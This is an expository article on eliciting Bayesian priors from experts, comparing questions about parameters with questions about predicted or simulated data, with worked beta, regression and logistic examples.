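# Eliciting Bayesian priors by showing experts simulated data

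## Priors, parameters and predicted data

Prior elicitation turns what a person knows about a subject into a probability distribution that a statistician can use. A Bayesian analysis starts from this distribution, which describes how plausible the different values of each unknown quantity are, and revises it as data come in. The people who know most about the subject, such as doctors, engineers or ecologists, usually have little practice in stating distributions, and many of the quantities in a statistical model are ones that nobody observes. Predictive graphical elicitation tries to get around these problems by having the expert look at, draw or put together data that the model could produce. A program then infers the distribution from her responses.

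### A success probability

Suppose a hospital is about to try a new treatment and wants to know how often patients respond to it. Write θ for the probability that a patient responds. This θ is a parameter, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model. What the hospital does observe is patients, each of whom responds or does not. If n patients receive the treatment and each responds independently with probability θ, the number of responders y follows the binomial distribution:

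p(y | θ) = C(n, y) θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y)

Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to pick y patients out of n. The same expression, viewed as a function of θ with the observed y held fixed, is the likelihood. The prior, p(θ), describes what someone believes about θ before seeing the new data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, p(θ | y), which describes what that person should believe about θ after seeing the data.

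The usual prior for a probability like θ is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b, called hyperparameters, determine the prior's shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). The beta distribution is convenient here because the posterior is also a beta distribution, with a + y in place of a and b + n − y in place of b. So a acts like a count of responders already seen, and b like a count of non-responders. Their sum is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would provide the same amount of information.

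Suppose a specialist's prior for the response rate is Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 0.3 and carries as much weight as data from 20 patients. A colleague who claims to know nothing uses Beta(1, 1), which is flat between 0 and 1. If four of five treated patients respond, the specialist's posterior mean is 0.40 and the colleague's is 0.71, a difference that could easily decide whether the trial continues. If 400 of 500 patients respond, also 80 per cent, the posterior means are 0.78 and 0.80, and the choice of prior hardly matters.

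The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion. If the prior is worth M observations and the data contain N, the prior mean has weight M/(M + N) and the observed proportion has weight N/(M + N). Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior-likelihood discordance*, interpret the prior mean's weight as the share of the information that the prior contributes. For the specialist, that share is 80 per cent after five patients and just under 4 per cent after 500.

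Elicitation is therefore worthwhile mainly when data are scarce and someone has relevant knowledge. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme case in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, in which a company wants to estimate the probability that its new security system will fail. The company can get failure data only from actual breaches. A single breach would add one observation and probably lead the company to change the system, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

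An elicitation therefore has to recover M as well as the mean. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, a British government report, contains two graphs of beliefs about a proportion. Both have 0.5 as the most likely value, but one is a narrow peak and the other is almost level from 0 to 1. Only the first would justify using 0.5 for an important decision. Experts can often give a best guess, but putting a number on how sure they are is harder.

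### From the prior to data

A prior on θ implies a distribution for data too. The prior predictive distribution is the distribution of data that the model and the prior together imply:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral weights the probability of the outcome y at each value of θ by how plausible that value is, then adds up the results. It is often awkward to compute, but simulating from p(y) takes two steps. The first is to draw a value of θ from the prior, say 0.24. The second is to draw data from the model at that value, for instance ten patients of whom three respond. Each round keeps the number of responders and discards θ, and the next round starts with a new draw from the prior. A few thousand rounds approximate p(y) well.

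For the specialist's Beta(6, 14) and a group of ten patients, the expected number of responders is 3. The chance that nobody responds is 5.7 per cent, and the chance that six or more respond is 8.5 per cent. If the specialist were certain that θ was exactly 0.3, those chances would be 2.8 and 4.7 per cent. Uncertainty about θ makes both outcomes more likely. The variance of the number of responders is 3.0, of which 2.0 is sampling variation (chance differences between groups of patients with the same θ) and 1.0 comes from uncertainty about θ. An expert who predicts data has to allow for both. *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a review of the field by Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), lists the difficulty of separating the two among the main problems with asking about data.

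### An ordinary session

*elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025), which describes a software package for elicitation, divides the work into four stages, following *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* (Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, 2005). In the setup stage, someone chooses the model, finds the expert and decides what to ask. In the elicitation stage, the expert answers. In the fitting stage, a calculation turns the answers into a prior. In the assessment stage, the expert judges whether the result is plausible, and if it is not, the process returns to an earlier stage.

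These stages involve an expert, who knows the subject; an analyst, who builds the model and forms the prior; and a facilitator, who asks the questions and guides the session. One person may be both analyst and facilitator, and Mikkola and colleagues point out that the facilitator can also be software.

Most sessions use parameter-based elicitation, in which the expert answers questions about the parameter itself. The best-documented protocol is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of templates, slides and software by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan. O'Hagan (2019) describes the procedure in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. After training and a review of the evidence, the expert writes down a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. Next she gives her median, the value that she thinks the parameter is equally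 likely to be above or below. She then gives her quartiles. The lower quartile splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts, and the upper quartile does the same above it. The facilitator challenges her answers at each step.

Asking experts for quartiles rather than a 95 per cent interval avoids the tails of the distribution, where people have to judge small probabilities. In an exercise on a course, O'Hagan asked people to imagine they were taxi drivers taking a customer to Heathrow. He first asked some for a journey time that they were 95 per cent sure of not exceeding, and others for a time that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people interpret both phrases as "very likely" and do not distinguish one small probability from another.

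In the hospital example, suppose the specialist answers 0.23, 0.29 and 0.37. The program looks for the a and b whose cumulative distribution function F comes closest to the answers, by minimising

[F(0.23) − 0.25]² + [F(0.29) − 0.5]² + [F(0.37) − 0.75]²

and arrives at something very near Beta(6, 14). Three answers for two hyperparameters is one more than the fit strictly requires. The surplus is useful, since people's answers are imprecise and a compromise between them probably comes closer to what they think. What the answers cannot supply is the tails. Many distributions share the same quartiles and differ widely further out, so the analyst's choice of the beta family settles that part of the prior.

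MATCH is a free web tool that gives SHELF's code an easier interface. Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014), in *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*, built it so that a facilitator and an expert in different places can work on the same display. It offers five methods, including the quartile method and the roulette method. In the roulette method, the expert distributes a fixed number of chips among bins that cover the range of the parameter. The share of chips in a bin is her probability that the parameter lies there. With 20 chips and bins one tenth wide, the specialist might put three chips between 0.1 and 0.2, seven in the next bin, then six, three and one. Her seven chips out of 20 mean a probability of 35 per cent that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The tool fits a distribution and draws it. It can also report further points, in this case that θ has a 5 per cent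 chance of lying below about 0.15 and a 5 per cent chance of lying above about 0.48. The expert can accept these or revise her chips.

Morris and colleagues found that users tend to consider the roulette method the easiest of the five, but an easier method can be less accurate. The SHELF guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles (which cut the range into three equally likely parts) instead. O'Hagan explains that experts using roulette are tempted to arrange their chips into a nice shape and tend to spread probability too evenly over the bins they see. When he asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, those who had a single bin for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw the same range split into two bins gave them an average total of 0.104. He admits that the sample is too small to prove the effect.

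The expert still has to learn what a quartile is. In 2014, O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over. Training, a practice round and a review of the evidence took up the morning, and the five experts turned to the first real quantity at 2:15 pm. The facilitator needs skill too, though how much is less clear. On the framework's older web page, *SHELF*, O'Hagan says that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent session. According to the 2019 article, the facilitator should have expertise in eliciting knowledge and be familiar with the protocol.

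### Asking about data instead

In predictive elicitation, a facilitator asks the expert about data that could be observed, and the prior is derived from her answers. Without mentioning the parameter θ, the facilitator might ask how many of the next ten patients are likely to respond, and what number of responders would surprise her.

The idea took shape gradually. In 1967 Robert Winkler compared four ways to elicit a beta prior for a success probability, and Mikkola and colleagues describe two of them that already brought in data. With equivalent prior samples, the expert states her best estimate of θ and the size of the sample to which her knowledge is equivalent. With hypothetical future samples, she states her estimate, hears about an imaginary sample, and states her estimate again. The specialist starts at 0.3. Told to imagine that ten new patients have all responded, she moves to m.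 Since her new mean should equal (0.3M + 10)/(M + 10), the analyst can solve for the worth of her prior:

M = 10(1 − m)/(m − 0.3)

An answer of 0.53 gives an M of about 20, while an answer of 0.8 gives an M of 4, which means the expert was not very sure of her first estimate. The method relies on her updating by Bayes' rule. It is a hybrid because she responds to data, but both of her answers are estimates of the parameter.

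Winkler, Smith and Kulkarni (1978), in *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions*, asked experts for distributions of the variable to be forecast, arguing that models and their parameters are hard to think about intuitively. Two years later Joseph Kadane, Winkler and three colleagues published a method for linear regression, where the parameters are slopes, each giving the change in the outcome when one predictor rises by a unit and the others stay fixed. The expert gives her median for the outcome at chosen predictor values and never states a slope. A least-squares fit through those medians gives the centre of the prior, and further quantiles of the outcome give its spread. Kadane and colleagues declined to say whether parameters exist in any philosophical sense, but argued, in a passage that Mikkola and colleagues quote, that "even experienced observers have trouble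 answering questions on their beliefs about them."

Kadane and Wolfson (1998), in *Experiences in Elicitation*, contrast asking experts for predictions with asking about parameters, which they called structural elicitation. The case for predictions is strongest when a model has several parameters whose values are related. Few experts have any opinion on the correlation between two regression slopes, but their predictions contain that information indirectly. The case is weaker when the expert already thinks in parameters, as Kadane and Wolfson believed economists do, or when the parameter has a plain meaning outside the model, such as the weight of a star, an example from Mikkola and colleagues. A success probability is an intermediate case, since most people can picture it as the proportion of responders in a very long run of patients.

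Predictive elicitation shifts work from the expert to the analyst. When experts answer questions about parameters, the analyst only has to find a distribution that matches their answers. Bockting and Bürkner explain that if the questions are about data, the analyst must also translate beliefs about outcomes into beliefs about parameters, and more than one prior may fit the answers. Most existing methods for this translation work for only one kind of model. Mikkola and colleagues tabulated 27 methods that ask about observable quantities and found only one that was general.

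### Pictures, questions and feedback

Whether an elicitation tool is graphical is separate from whether it elicits judgements about data, though the two are easily confused. Falconer and colleagues, for instance, put plots of distributions and plots of data in one class of graphical methods. The roulette method is graphical, but SHELF and MATCH use it to elicit judgements about a parameter. A facilitator who asks over the telephone how many of ten patients will respond is doing predictive elicitation without a picture.

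The roulette method can also use the same chips to elicit predictions, if the bins run from 0 to 10 responders among the next ten patients. The specialist should now spread her chips more widely, because the number of responders varies by chance even when θ is fixed. Her belief about θ has a standard deviation of 0.10, while her prediction for the proportion responding among ten patients has a standard deviation of 0.17. If the analyst mistook the histogram of her predictions for her belief about θ, he would fit a beta distribution worth 6 patients, although her knowledge is worth 20. An expert who forgets about sampling variation when she predicts will get a prior that is too confident. Because experts can draw their beliefs about either parameters or data, a finding that people like drawing, or draw accurately, does not by itself support asking them about data.

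Simulated data can also enter a session at two different points. Some tools use the data to question the expert. She might pick the most plausible of several simulated datasets, and the tool then uses her choice to calculate the prior. Other tools use the data as feedback on a prior she has already stated, which is usually called a prior predictive check. After fitting Beta(6, 14) to the specialist's quartiles, for example, the program might show her 20 simulated groups of ten patients. Typically, six or more patients respond in one or two of these groups. If that seems absurd to her, she changes her quartiles, but the program doesn't use her reaction itself in any calculation.

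When simulated data are used only to check a prior, the expert must still answer questions about parameters, so she needs training in quartiles or chips before she sees any data. The check can reveal a bad prior, but it also carries a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one saw. O'Hagan asked people on his courses, about 90 for each version of the exercise, for the probabilities that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 8 million and that it exceeded 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities to both. An expert who judges data simulated from her own first answer may stay close to that answer for the same reason. Asking her about datasets instead of parameters does not remove the risk, because somebody has to decide which datasets she sees first.

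### How to judge a method

Mikkola and colleagues take four standards for an elicitation method from clinical research. Validity means that the prior captures what the expert believes. Reliability means that repeating the elicitation produces the same prior. Responsiveness means that the prior changes when the expert's beliefs change. Feasibility depends on how much time, money and effort the method requires.

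A prior is valid if it matches the expert's opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct. A specialist who wrongly expects 30 per cent of patients to respond has a valid prior if it is centred on 0.3. Validity is very hard to test because nobody can observe her beliefs directly and compare them with the prior. Researchers can get around this by training participants on data from a known model and then checking how well each elicitation method recovers it. These experiments can produce firm results, but they test beliefs formed an hour earlier rather than knowledge built up over a career. Asking experts whether they are satisfied with their priors is simpler, but the biases that distorted a prior may also distort the expert's opinion of it.

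The standards can also conflict. A program that returned Beta(6, 14) whatever the expert did would be perfectly reliable and very quick, but useless. Even with a serious method, a short session may mean that the task was easy or that the expert found it a strain and hurried through. Mikkola and colleagues found very few empirical comparisons of elicitation methods, all tied to particular applications, and the experiment they cite in support of the roulette method's validity, reliability and feasibility had 12 subjects. Predictive tools are most promising for feasibility, because they may reduce the hours that experts spend in training. Any time saved has to be weighed against the other three standards and the extra work for the analyst.

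## What questions about data can reveal about a prior

A prior derived from an expert's answers about data can match the expert's beliefs only if the answers contain enough information to determine it. They often do, but the answers to some sensible questions are consistent with a range of priors, however carefully the expert responds.

### The argument for observables only

Some statisticians would ask experts only about data. Kadane and Wolfson found some agreement in the literature that "experts should be asked to assess only observable quantities", so that experts can answer without knowing what a parameter is. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of guidance on structured expert elicitation, lists five guidelines that recommend asking about observable quantities and two that treat this as one option.

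Mikkola and colleagues trace the preference for asking experts about data rather than parameters to a long dispute about what parameters are. A forecast of how many of the next ten patients will respond can eventually be checked, but the parameter θ can never be observed. Thinking of θ as a long-run proportion weakens this objection when θ is a success probability, but it helps little with a neural network, whose thousands of parameters have no interpretation.

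Even people who know what a parameter means may not foresee what their prior on it implies. Logistic regression models the probability θ of an event through log(θ/(1 − θ)) = α + βx. An analyst who wants to seem neutral might give α and β normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 25. *Logistic regression models* (2025) cites work by Seaman and colleagues showing that these priors put most of the probability for θ near 0 and 1. At x = 0, the priors imply an 85 per cent chance that θ is below 0.01 or above 0.99. Hardly any doctor believes that about a treatment, and a question about patients would have exposed the problem immediately.

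The rule still seems too strong. Kadane and Wolfson themselves made an exception for economists, probably because of where economists get their knowledge. An economist who has read dozens of published estimates of how demand responds to price has learned about the parameter itself. To predict next month's sales in one shop, she would also have to account for weather, local competition and luck, about which she may know nothing. The hospital specialist has learned from patients, so she would have to translate what she has seen in them into a judgment about the parameter.

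### What a single prediction leaves open

Suppose the facilitator asks for the probability that the next patient responds, and the specialist answers two thirds. Her prior could be Beta(2, 1), which is equivalent to 3 observations, or Beta(200, 100), which is equivalent to 300. Both fit her answer, because the probability that a single patient responds is the mean of the prior, which is 2/3 in both cases. But if none of the next ten patients responds, the mean falls to 0.15 under the first prior and only to 0.65 under the second.

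Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2015) met the same problem in *Elicitation for Aggregation*. They wanted to pool forecasts from several people, which requires knowing how much evidence lies behind each forecast. They proved that a forecast of one observation is enough only if, roughly speaking, no two settings of the hyperparameters produce the same forecast.

Counts can satisfy this condition, unlike yes-or-no trials. If birds pass a birdwatcher at a constant rate, the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Any extra variance in her forecast must come from uncertainty about the rate. If her prior is a gamma distribution equivalent to n minutes of watching, the variance of her forecast is its mean multiplied by 1 + 1/n. If she expects 4 birds with a variance of 5, her prior is therefore equivalent to 4 minutes of watching. With the same mean and a variance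 of 4.4, it is equivalent to 10 minutes.

For yes-or-no trials, Frongillo and colleagues ask about two trials at once. The expert gives the probability p that the first succeeds and the probability c that both turn out the same way. If she were certain of θ, c would equal s = p² + (1 − p)². Uncertainty about θ makes agreement more likely, because whatever made the first patient respond may well apply to the second. For a beta prior worth M observations,

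c = s + (1 − s)/(M + 1), so that M = (1 − c)/(c − s)

Beta(2, 1) gives a c of 0.667 and Beta(200, 100) gives 0.557, so two answers are now enough to tell the priors apart. However, people may not be able to give the second answer accurately enough. For the earlier specialist with a Beta(6, 14) prior, s is 0.58 and c is 0.60. If she answered 0.59, the analyst would credit her with 41 observations instead of 20, and if she answered 0.61, with 13. If she treated the two patients as independent, she would calculate 0.58, which implies that she is certain of θ.

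### Separating ignorance from chance

Asking for a whole distribution, and not just one probability, provides more information, but the spread of a prediction still mixes two things. Suppose the outcome is the fall in a patient's blood pressure. Individual falls follow a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ², and the specialist's prior for θ is normal with variance s². Her prediction for one patient then has variance

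σ² + s²

If she reports a standard deviation of 5, the variance is 25, which is the sum of the variance between patients, σ², and the variance of her prior for the average fall, s². These could be 9 and 16, meaning that patients are fairly alike and she knows little about the average, or 16 and 9, meaning that patients differ more and she knows the average better. The effective sample size of her prior is σ²/s², which is 0.56 patients in the first case and 1.8 in the second. After results from four patients, her prior would have 12 per cent of the weight in the first case and 31 per cent in the second. An analyst who knows σ² from earlier studies can subtract it from 25 to find s², but otherwise he needs to ask her another question.

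In the binomial model, σ² is not a separate unknown, because θ itself determines how much groups of patients vary by chance. The analyst can therefore work out exactly how much wider a prediction should be than the prior behind it. Let P be the proportion of successes in N trials, and let the beta prior have mean m, variance V and worth M = a + b. The variance of P is the variance of its expected value, which is θ, plus the average sampling variance:

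Var(P) = V + E[θ(1 − θ)]/N

Since E(θ²) = V + m², the expectation on the right is m(1 − m) − V. The variance of a beta distribution is V = m(1 − m)/(M + 1), so m(1 − m) = (M + 1)V, and the expectation reduces to MV. Substituting gives

Var(P) = V + MV/N = V × (a + b + N)/N

For Beta(67, 33) and a group of 100, the multiplier is 200/100, so the prediction has twice the variance of the prior, and a standard deviation of 0.066 instead of 0.047. If the analyst mistakes the prediction for the expert's belief about θ and fits a beta distribution to it, he gets a prior equivalent to 49.5 observations, when her knowledge is equivalent to 100.

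More generally, this mistake produces a prior worth (M + 1)N/(M + N) − 1 observations. The result stays below N − 1 however much the expert knows. A surgeon with thirty years of cases who predicts the results of ten operations would be given a prior worth fewer than nine observations. When N is 1, the formula gives zero, which is the single-trial problem again.

Experts can make the opposite mistake and report their uncertainty about θ as if it were their uncertainty about the group. In the Beta(67, 33) example, the reported variance would then be slightly smaller than chance alone would produce if θ were known exactly. No beta prior fits such an answer, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. With a group of 400, the analyst would get no such warning, and the calculation would give a prior worth about 134 observations, a third too many.

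### Asking about averages and differences

The multiplier (M + N)/N approaches 1 as N grows, so one remedy is to ask about a very large group. For an expert whose knowledge is equivalent to 100 observations, a prediction for 10,000 patients has only 1 per cent more variance than the prior. Mikkola and colleagues describe a similar 1988 proposal by Kadane and Winkler, in which the expert considers only the mean of the outcomes and answers separate questions about how much the outcomes vary.

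Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models*, applied this with industrial chemists. Their program asks for the average yield over a large number of experiments under the same conditions. A chemist understands the question but has never seen such an average, and in the simplest model it is the parameter itself. Asking about averages therefore solves the problem of sampling variation but loses some of the advantage of asking about observable quantities.

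To learn about σ², the program asks the chemist to imagine two experiments under identical conditions and give her median for the absolute difference between their yields. Subtracting one yield from the other cancels the unknown average, so the difference has variance 2σ². The same question would separate the two sources of variance in the blood pressure example. If the specialist's median difference between two patients is about 2.9, σ² is 9 and the remaining 16 is her uncertainty about the average. If it is 3.8, σ² is 16 and her uncertainty about the average is 9.

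### Asking how an opinion would change

Winkler's method of hypothetical future samples infers an expert's confidence from how far imaginary results move their opinion. It rests on an idea that *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) traces to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1950 that every prior should be interpretable as the result of an earlier, hypothetical experiment. The larger that experiment, the less the results from ten new patients should change the expert's mind.

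Suppose an expert raises her mean for θ from 0.6 to 0.7 when she imagines that ten new patients have all responded. The worth M of her prior then has to satisfy

(0.6M + 10)/(M + 10) = 0.7

Multiplying out gives 0.6M + 10 = 0.7M + 7, so M = 30. Her prior is Beta(18, 12), and adding ten successes gives Beta(28, 12), which does have a mean of 0.7.

The method's weakness is that people do not update by Bayes' rule. Garthwaite and Dickey cite experiments from the 1960s in which subjects changed their opinions too little when they saw new evidence, a bias known as conservatism. If the expert with the Beta(18, 12) prior moves only half as far as she should, to 0.65, the formula gives an M of 70 instead of 30, which overstates the evidence behind her prior.

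Chaloner and Duncan (1983), in *Assessment of a Beta Prior Distribution*, built a computer program that asks the expert about the most probable number of successes. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* (1988) simulated random elicitation errors and found that a method based on imaginary results appeared less sensitive to them than Chaloner and Duncan's method. The most probable count, or mode, is also a coarse measure of the expert's confidence. Among ten patients it is 3 for both Beta(6, 14) and Beta(60, 140), so a program that relies on modes needs further answers to tell those priors apart.

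Another way to deal with error is to ask several times. In *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*, Elfadaly and Garthwaite do this with the question about differences between pairs. The expert first gives her median difference. The program then shows her hypothetical differences as arrows along an axis, and she clicks on the axis to give a new median. How much she revises her median determines the degrees of freedom ν, which act as the effective sample size of her opinion about σ².

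In their illustration, the first median is 3.0 and the first hypothetical difference is 1.5. Under their formula, a new median of 2.74 means that ν is 5, and one of 2.87 means that ν is 10. Few people have beliefs precise enough to choose between those two medians. Some experts who used an earlier version also said that a single result was too trivial to affect their beliefs. The program therefore shows five sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 differences, each containing the previous one, and takes the geometric mean of the five estimates of ν. By the last set, the gap between the answers for 5 and 10 degrees of freedom is about twice as wide. The expert has to click inside a marked interval on the axis, which covers the medians that correspond to a ν between 1 and 50. Before averaging, the program lists the five estimates in a table and invites her to revise any median whose estimate looks inconsistent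 with the others.

Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, asked ten stroke rehabilitation clinicians, eight of whom had advanced research training, how much the average distance that patients could walk in six minutes would change over a year. The clinicians gave a best estimate before seeing any data, and another after each of 15 hypothetical results, which combined samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients with changes between −30 and +30 metres. They stated no probabilities and received no training in them. The researchers then calculated the normal prior whose posterior means came closest to all 16 answers.

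Many of the first answers were inconsistent with each other. The typical gap between a clinician's answers and the best-fitting ones ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 metres. After written feedback, seven clinicians revised their answers, and four of the five whose gaps had been 6 metres or more reduced them to below 4 metres. This suggests that experts may not need a morning of training, although the feedback itself taught them some of Bayes' rule by explaining that an estimate should lie between their initial opinion and the data, and closer to the data when the sample is larger. Some clinicians felt under pressure to change their answers.

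Answers can also be consistent without being believable. One clinician ended with a perfect fit and a prior standard deviation of zero, so no result could have changed the clinician's mind. Ouyang and colleagues describe most revisions to the priors as modest, but another clinician's standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 7.4 metres, which makes the prior about four times as influential.

### Regression: predictions instead of slopes

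Take a regression in which recovery time in days equals β₁ + β₂ × age, plus random error with variance σ². In the method that Kadane and colleagues published in 1980, the expert gives her median recovery time for patients of several ages, and the centre of the prior for the two coefficients is

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y

y is the column of medians. X has one row for each imagined patient, containing a 1 for the constant term and then the patient's age, and X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The formula is ordinary least squares applied to opinions instead of data. If the specialist's medians are 10, 13 and 18 days at ages 40, 60 and 80, X′X has rows (3, 180) and (180, 11,600), and X′y is (41, 2,620). Solving gives b = (1.67, 0.2), so she expects recovery to take 0.2 days longer for each year of age, though nobody asked her for that number. The fitted line passes through 9.7, 13.7 and 17.7 days,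 close to her medians. Garthwaite and Dickey report that a linear model represents people's medians quite well in a wide variety of situations.

The spread of the prior is harder. Let v₁ and v₂ be the prior variances of β₁ and β₂, and let w be their covariance. Her prediction for a patient of age x has variance

σ² + v₁ + 2xw + x²v₂

The analyst can work out v₂ and w by comparing her uncertainty at different ages. But her uncertainty depends on σ² and v₁ only through their sum, so, as in the 9 + 16 problem, he can't separate them no matter how many ages he asks about.

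Kadane and colleagues addressed this problem by using hypothetical data. The expert imagines a certain outcome at one age, then revises her median prediction for another age. How far she moves it depends on the covariance between the two predictions, and the random errors don't contribute to that covariance. The imaginary dataset grows in stages, and she gives a new median and upper quartile at each one. According to Mikkola and colleagues, the order of the questions also guarantees a valid covariance matrix, in which no combination of coefficients has a negative variance.

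The method is demanding for the expert. She has to revise her opinions repeatedly and state the value that the outcome has only a 6.25 per cent chance of exceeding. This extreme value is needed because it helps show how much she knows about σ². *Re-examining informative prior elicitation* notes that her prediction follows a t distribution. The less she knows about σ², the heavier its tails. The distance from the median to the extreme value is 3.1 times the distance to the upper quartile if the distribution has two degrees of freedom, and 2.3 times if she knows σ² exactly. Because these ratios are close, small errors in judging the tail, which people do badly, cause large errors in the result. Kadane and colleagues themselves found that the estimates were often extreme.

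Garthwaite and Dickey replaced most of this by asking the expert to choose the conditions under which she could best predict an experiment's result. She imagines that she will earn more for a more accurate prediction. The program fixes some of the conditions, and she chooses the rest. In the recovery example, she would choose the age at which she could best predict the average recovery time. The variance of that average at age x is v₁ + 2xw + x²v₂, which is smallest at x = −w/v₂, so her choice determines the ratio of the covariance w to the slope's variance v₂.

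Suppose she picks 60. She then puts the quartiles for the average recovery time 0.67 days either side of her median at age 60 and 1.35 days either side at age 80, which correspond to standard deviations of 1 and 2 days. Then v₂ = (4 − 1)/20² = 0.0075, w = −0.45 and v₁ = 28, so the correlation between the two coefficients is −0.98. A doctor would be very unlikely to volunteer that figure, but it follows from three answers she could plausibly give.

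This approach requires predictors that the expert can vary freely, so it does not work for categories such as sex, or for models with curves and interactions. The number of questions also grows with the number of predictors. Mikkola and colleagues say the 1980 method can handle at least four predictors, but not hundreds. The direction of people's errors is also uncertain. Experts in most settings give intervals that are too narrow, but subjects in Garthwaite's experiment with one predictor gave intervals that were too wide.

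### Conditional means priors

For yes-or-no outcomes, the best-known approach is the conditional means prior, which Edward Bedrick, Ronald Christensen and Wesley Johnson introduced in 1996. The expert considers as many sets of conditions as the model has coefficients and gives a beta distribution for the probability of the event under each set. Polson and Sokolov illustrate it with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed on a cold morning. The logistic model is log(μ/(1 − μ)) = α + βt, where μ is the probability that at least one O-ring fails at temperature t.

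Two temperatures are enough for two coefficients. At 31°F, the temperature on the day of the launch, Polson and Sokolov set the failure probability to Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8. At 81°F they set it to Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1. They consider these values consistent with engineers' assessments. The log-odds at the two means are 1.39 and −2.20, so β is about (−2.20 − 1.39)/50 = −0.072 per degree and α is about 3.6. A full prior comes from doing the same for every pair of probabilities, weighted by their beta densities. The change from probabilities to log-odds multiplies each density by μ(1 − μ), which gives

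p(α, β) ∝ μ₁⁸(1 − μ₁)² × μ₂¹(1 − μ₂)⁹

This is exactly the likelihood from 20 imaginary launches, ten at 31°F with eight failures and ten at 81°F with one. Ordinary software can therefore fit the model to the real and imaginary launches together. Seven of the 23 real launches had failures. Compared with a flat prior, adding the imaginary launches lowers the estimated failure probability at 31°F from 98.8 to 87.3 per cent and raises it at 81°F from 4.4 to 14.3 per cent. Because there are nearly as many imaginary launches as real ones, the choice of ten per temperature strongly affects the estimates, so it has to be elicited too.

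An engineer who says that eight launches out of ten would fail has given only a mean, which fits both Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20). Her confidence has to be judged from quartiles, imaginary results or her own estimate of how much her experience is worth. The method also assumes that her opinions at the two temperatures are independent, so that learning about failures at 31°F would not change her mind about 81°F. That may be tolerable for temperatures 50 degrees apart, but it would be absurd for 65°F and 70°F. Mikkola and colleagues list this assumption as one of the method's problems.

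### Different priors, identical predictions

In each case so far, an extra question could fill the gap. But even a complete and accurate predictive distribution can fit more than one prior. The probability of y successes in N trials depends on the prior only through the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θ to the power N, so two priors that share those averages predict the same data.

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), makes the same predictions for a group of three patients as a strange prior that allows θ to be only 0.211 or 0.789, each with probability one half. Both give a probability of one quarter to each possible number of responders. With four patients, their predictions differ only slightly. The chance that all four respond is 0.200 under the flat prior and 0.194 under the other. No expert could state predictions precisely enough to distinguish the two priors, and choosing between simulated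 groups of patients instead of stating numbers would not help her.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem ill-posed. Analysts usually require the prior to be smooth or to belong to a family with a few hyperparameters, so that an optimisation program can search for the prior that best fits the expert's answers. The beta family, for instance, excludes the two-valued prior in the example. This is reasonable, but the exclusion comes from the analyst, not from the expert's answers.

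In some models, different priors on the parameters lead to the same predictions about data. Ecologists who survey for a rare species use one probability for its presence at a site and another for detecting it if it is there. The chance of a sighting on a single visit is the product of the two. An ecologist should therefore expect sightings at 40 per cent of sites whether presence has a probability of 0.8 and detection 0.5, or the reverse. Swapping the priors for the two probabilities never changes a prediction about single visits, but it does change whether the species is thought to be scarce or merely hard to see.

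Results from single visits cannot distinguish the two cases either, so the part of the prior that predictions leave open carries over unchanged into the conclusions. A question about two visits to the same site would help, because the chance of a sighting on both is 0.20 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. In more complicated models, a suitable question may be hard to find. Mikkola and colleagues cite a warning by Stefan and colleagues that quite different combinations of highly correlated parameters can lead to similar data. If the ecologist knows from experience how often she overlooks the species, the analyst should ask her for that probability directly. Mikkola and colleagues propose a framework that combines answers about parameters and data in a single calculation.

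## Choosing between simulated datasets

*Graphical prior elicitation in univariate models* (Casement and Kahle, 2018) presents a tool that shows experts charts of simulated datasets and computes a prior from the charts they choose. It covers yes-or-no outcomes, counts and measurements. The expert still has to give one number at the end, which determines how strong the prior is. Casement and Kahle later developed a second tool, the phoropter method, designed to get the same information from further choices.

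### Five charts and one number

Suppose an analyst wants a surgeon's prior for θ, the probability that a patient recovers within a month. A program simulates five datasets of 100 patients, each with a different value of θ, and draws each as a bar chart of patients who did and did not recover. The surgeon picks the chart she finds most realistic. The program then simulates five more datasets, with values of θ from a narrower range around her choice, and she picks again. This continues until the range has shrunk to a single value, which the program uses as the mode of her prior, the value of θ she finds most plausible.

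A few rounds can be enough. If the first five values were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the surgeon picked 0.7, the next five might be 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78. A third round could narrow the mode to within about a percentage point. But if the program draws the datasets independently, random variation starts to matter at about this stage. The chart for 0.62 would show more recoveries than the chart for 0.66 about one time in four. The surgeon sees only the bars, but the program records the θ that generated them, so she can pick the chart that matches her belief and still give the program the wrong value.

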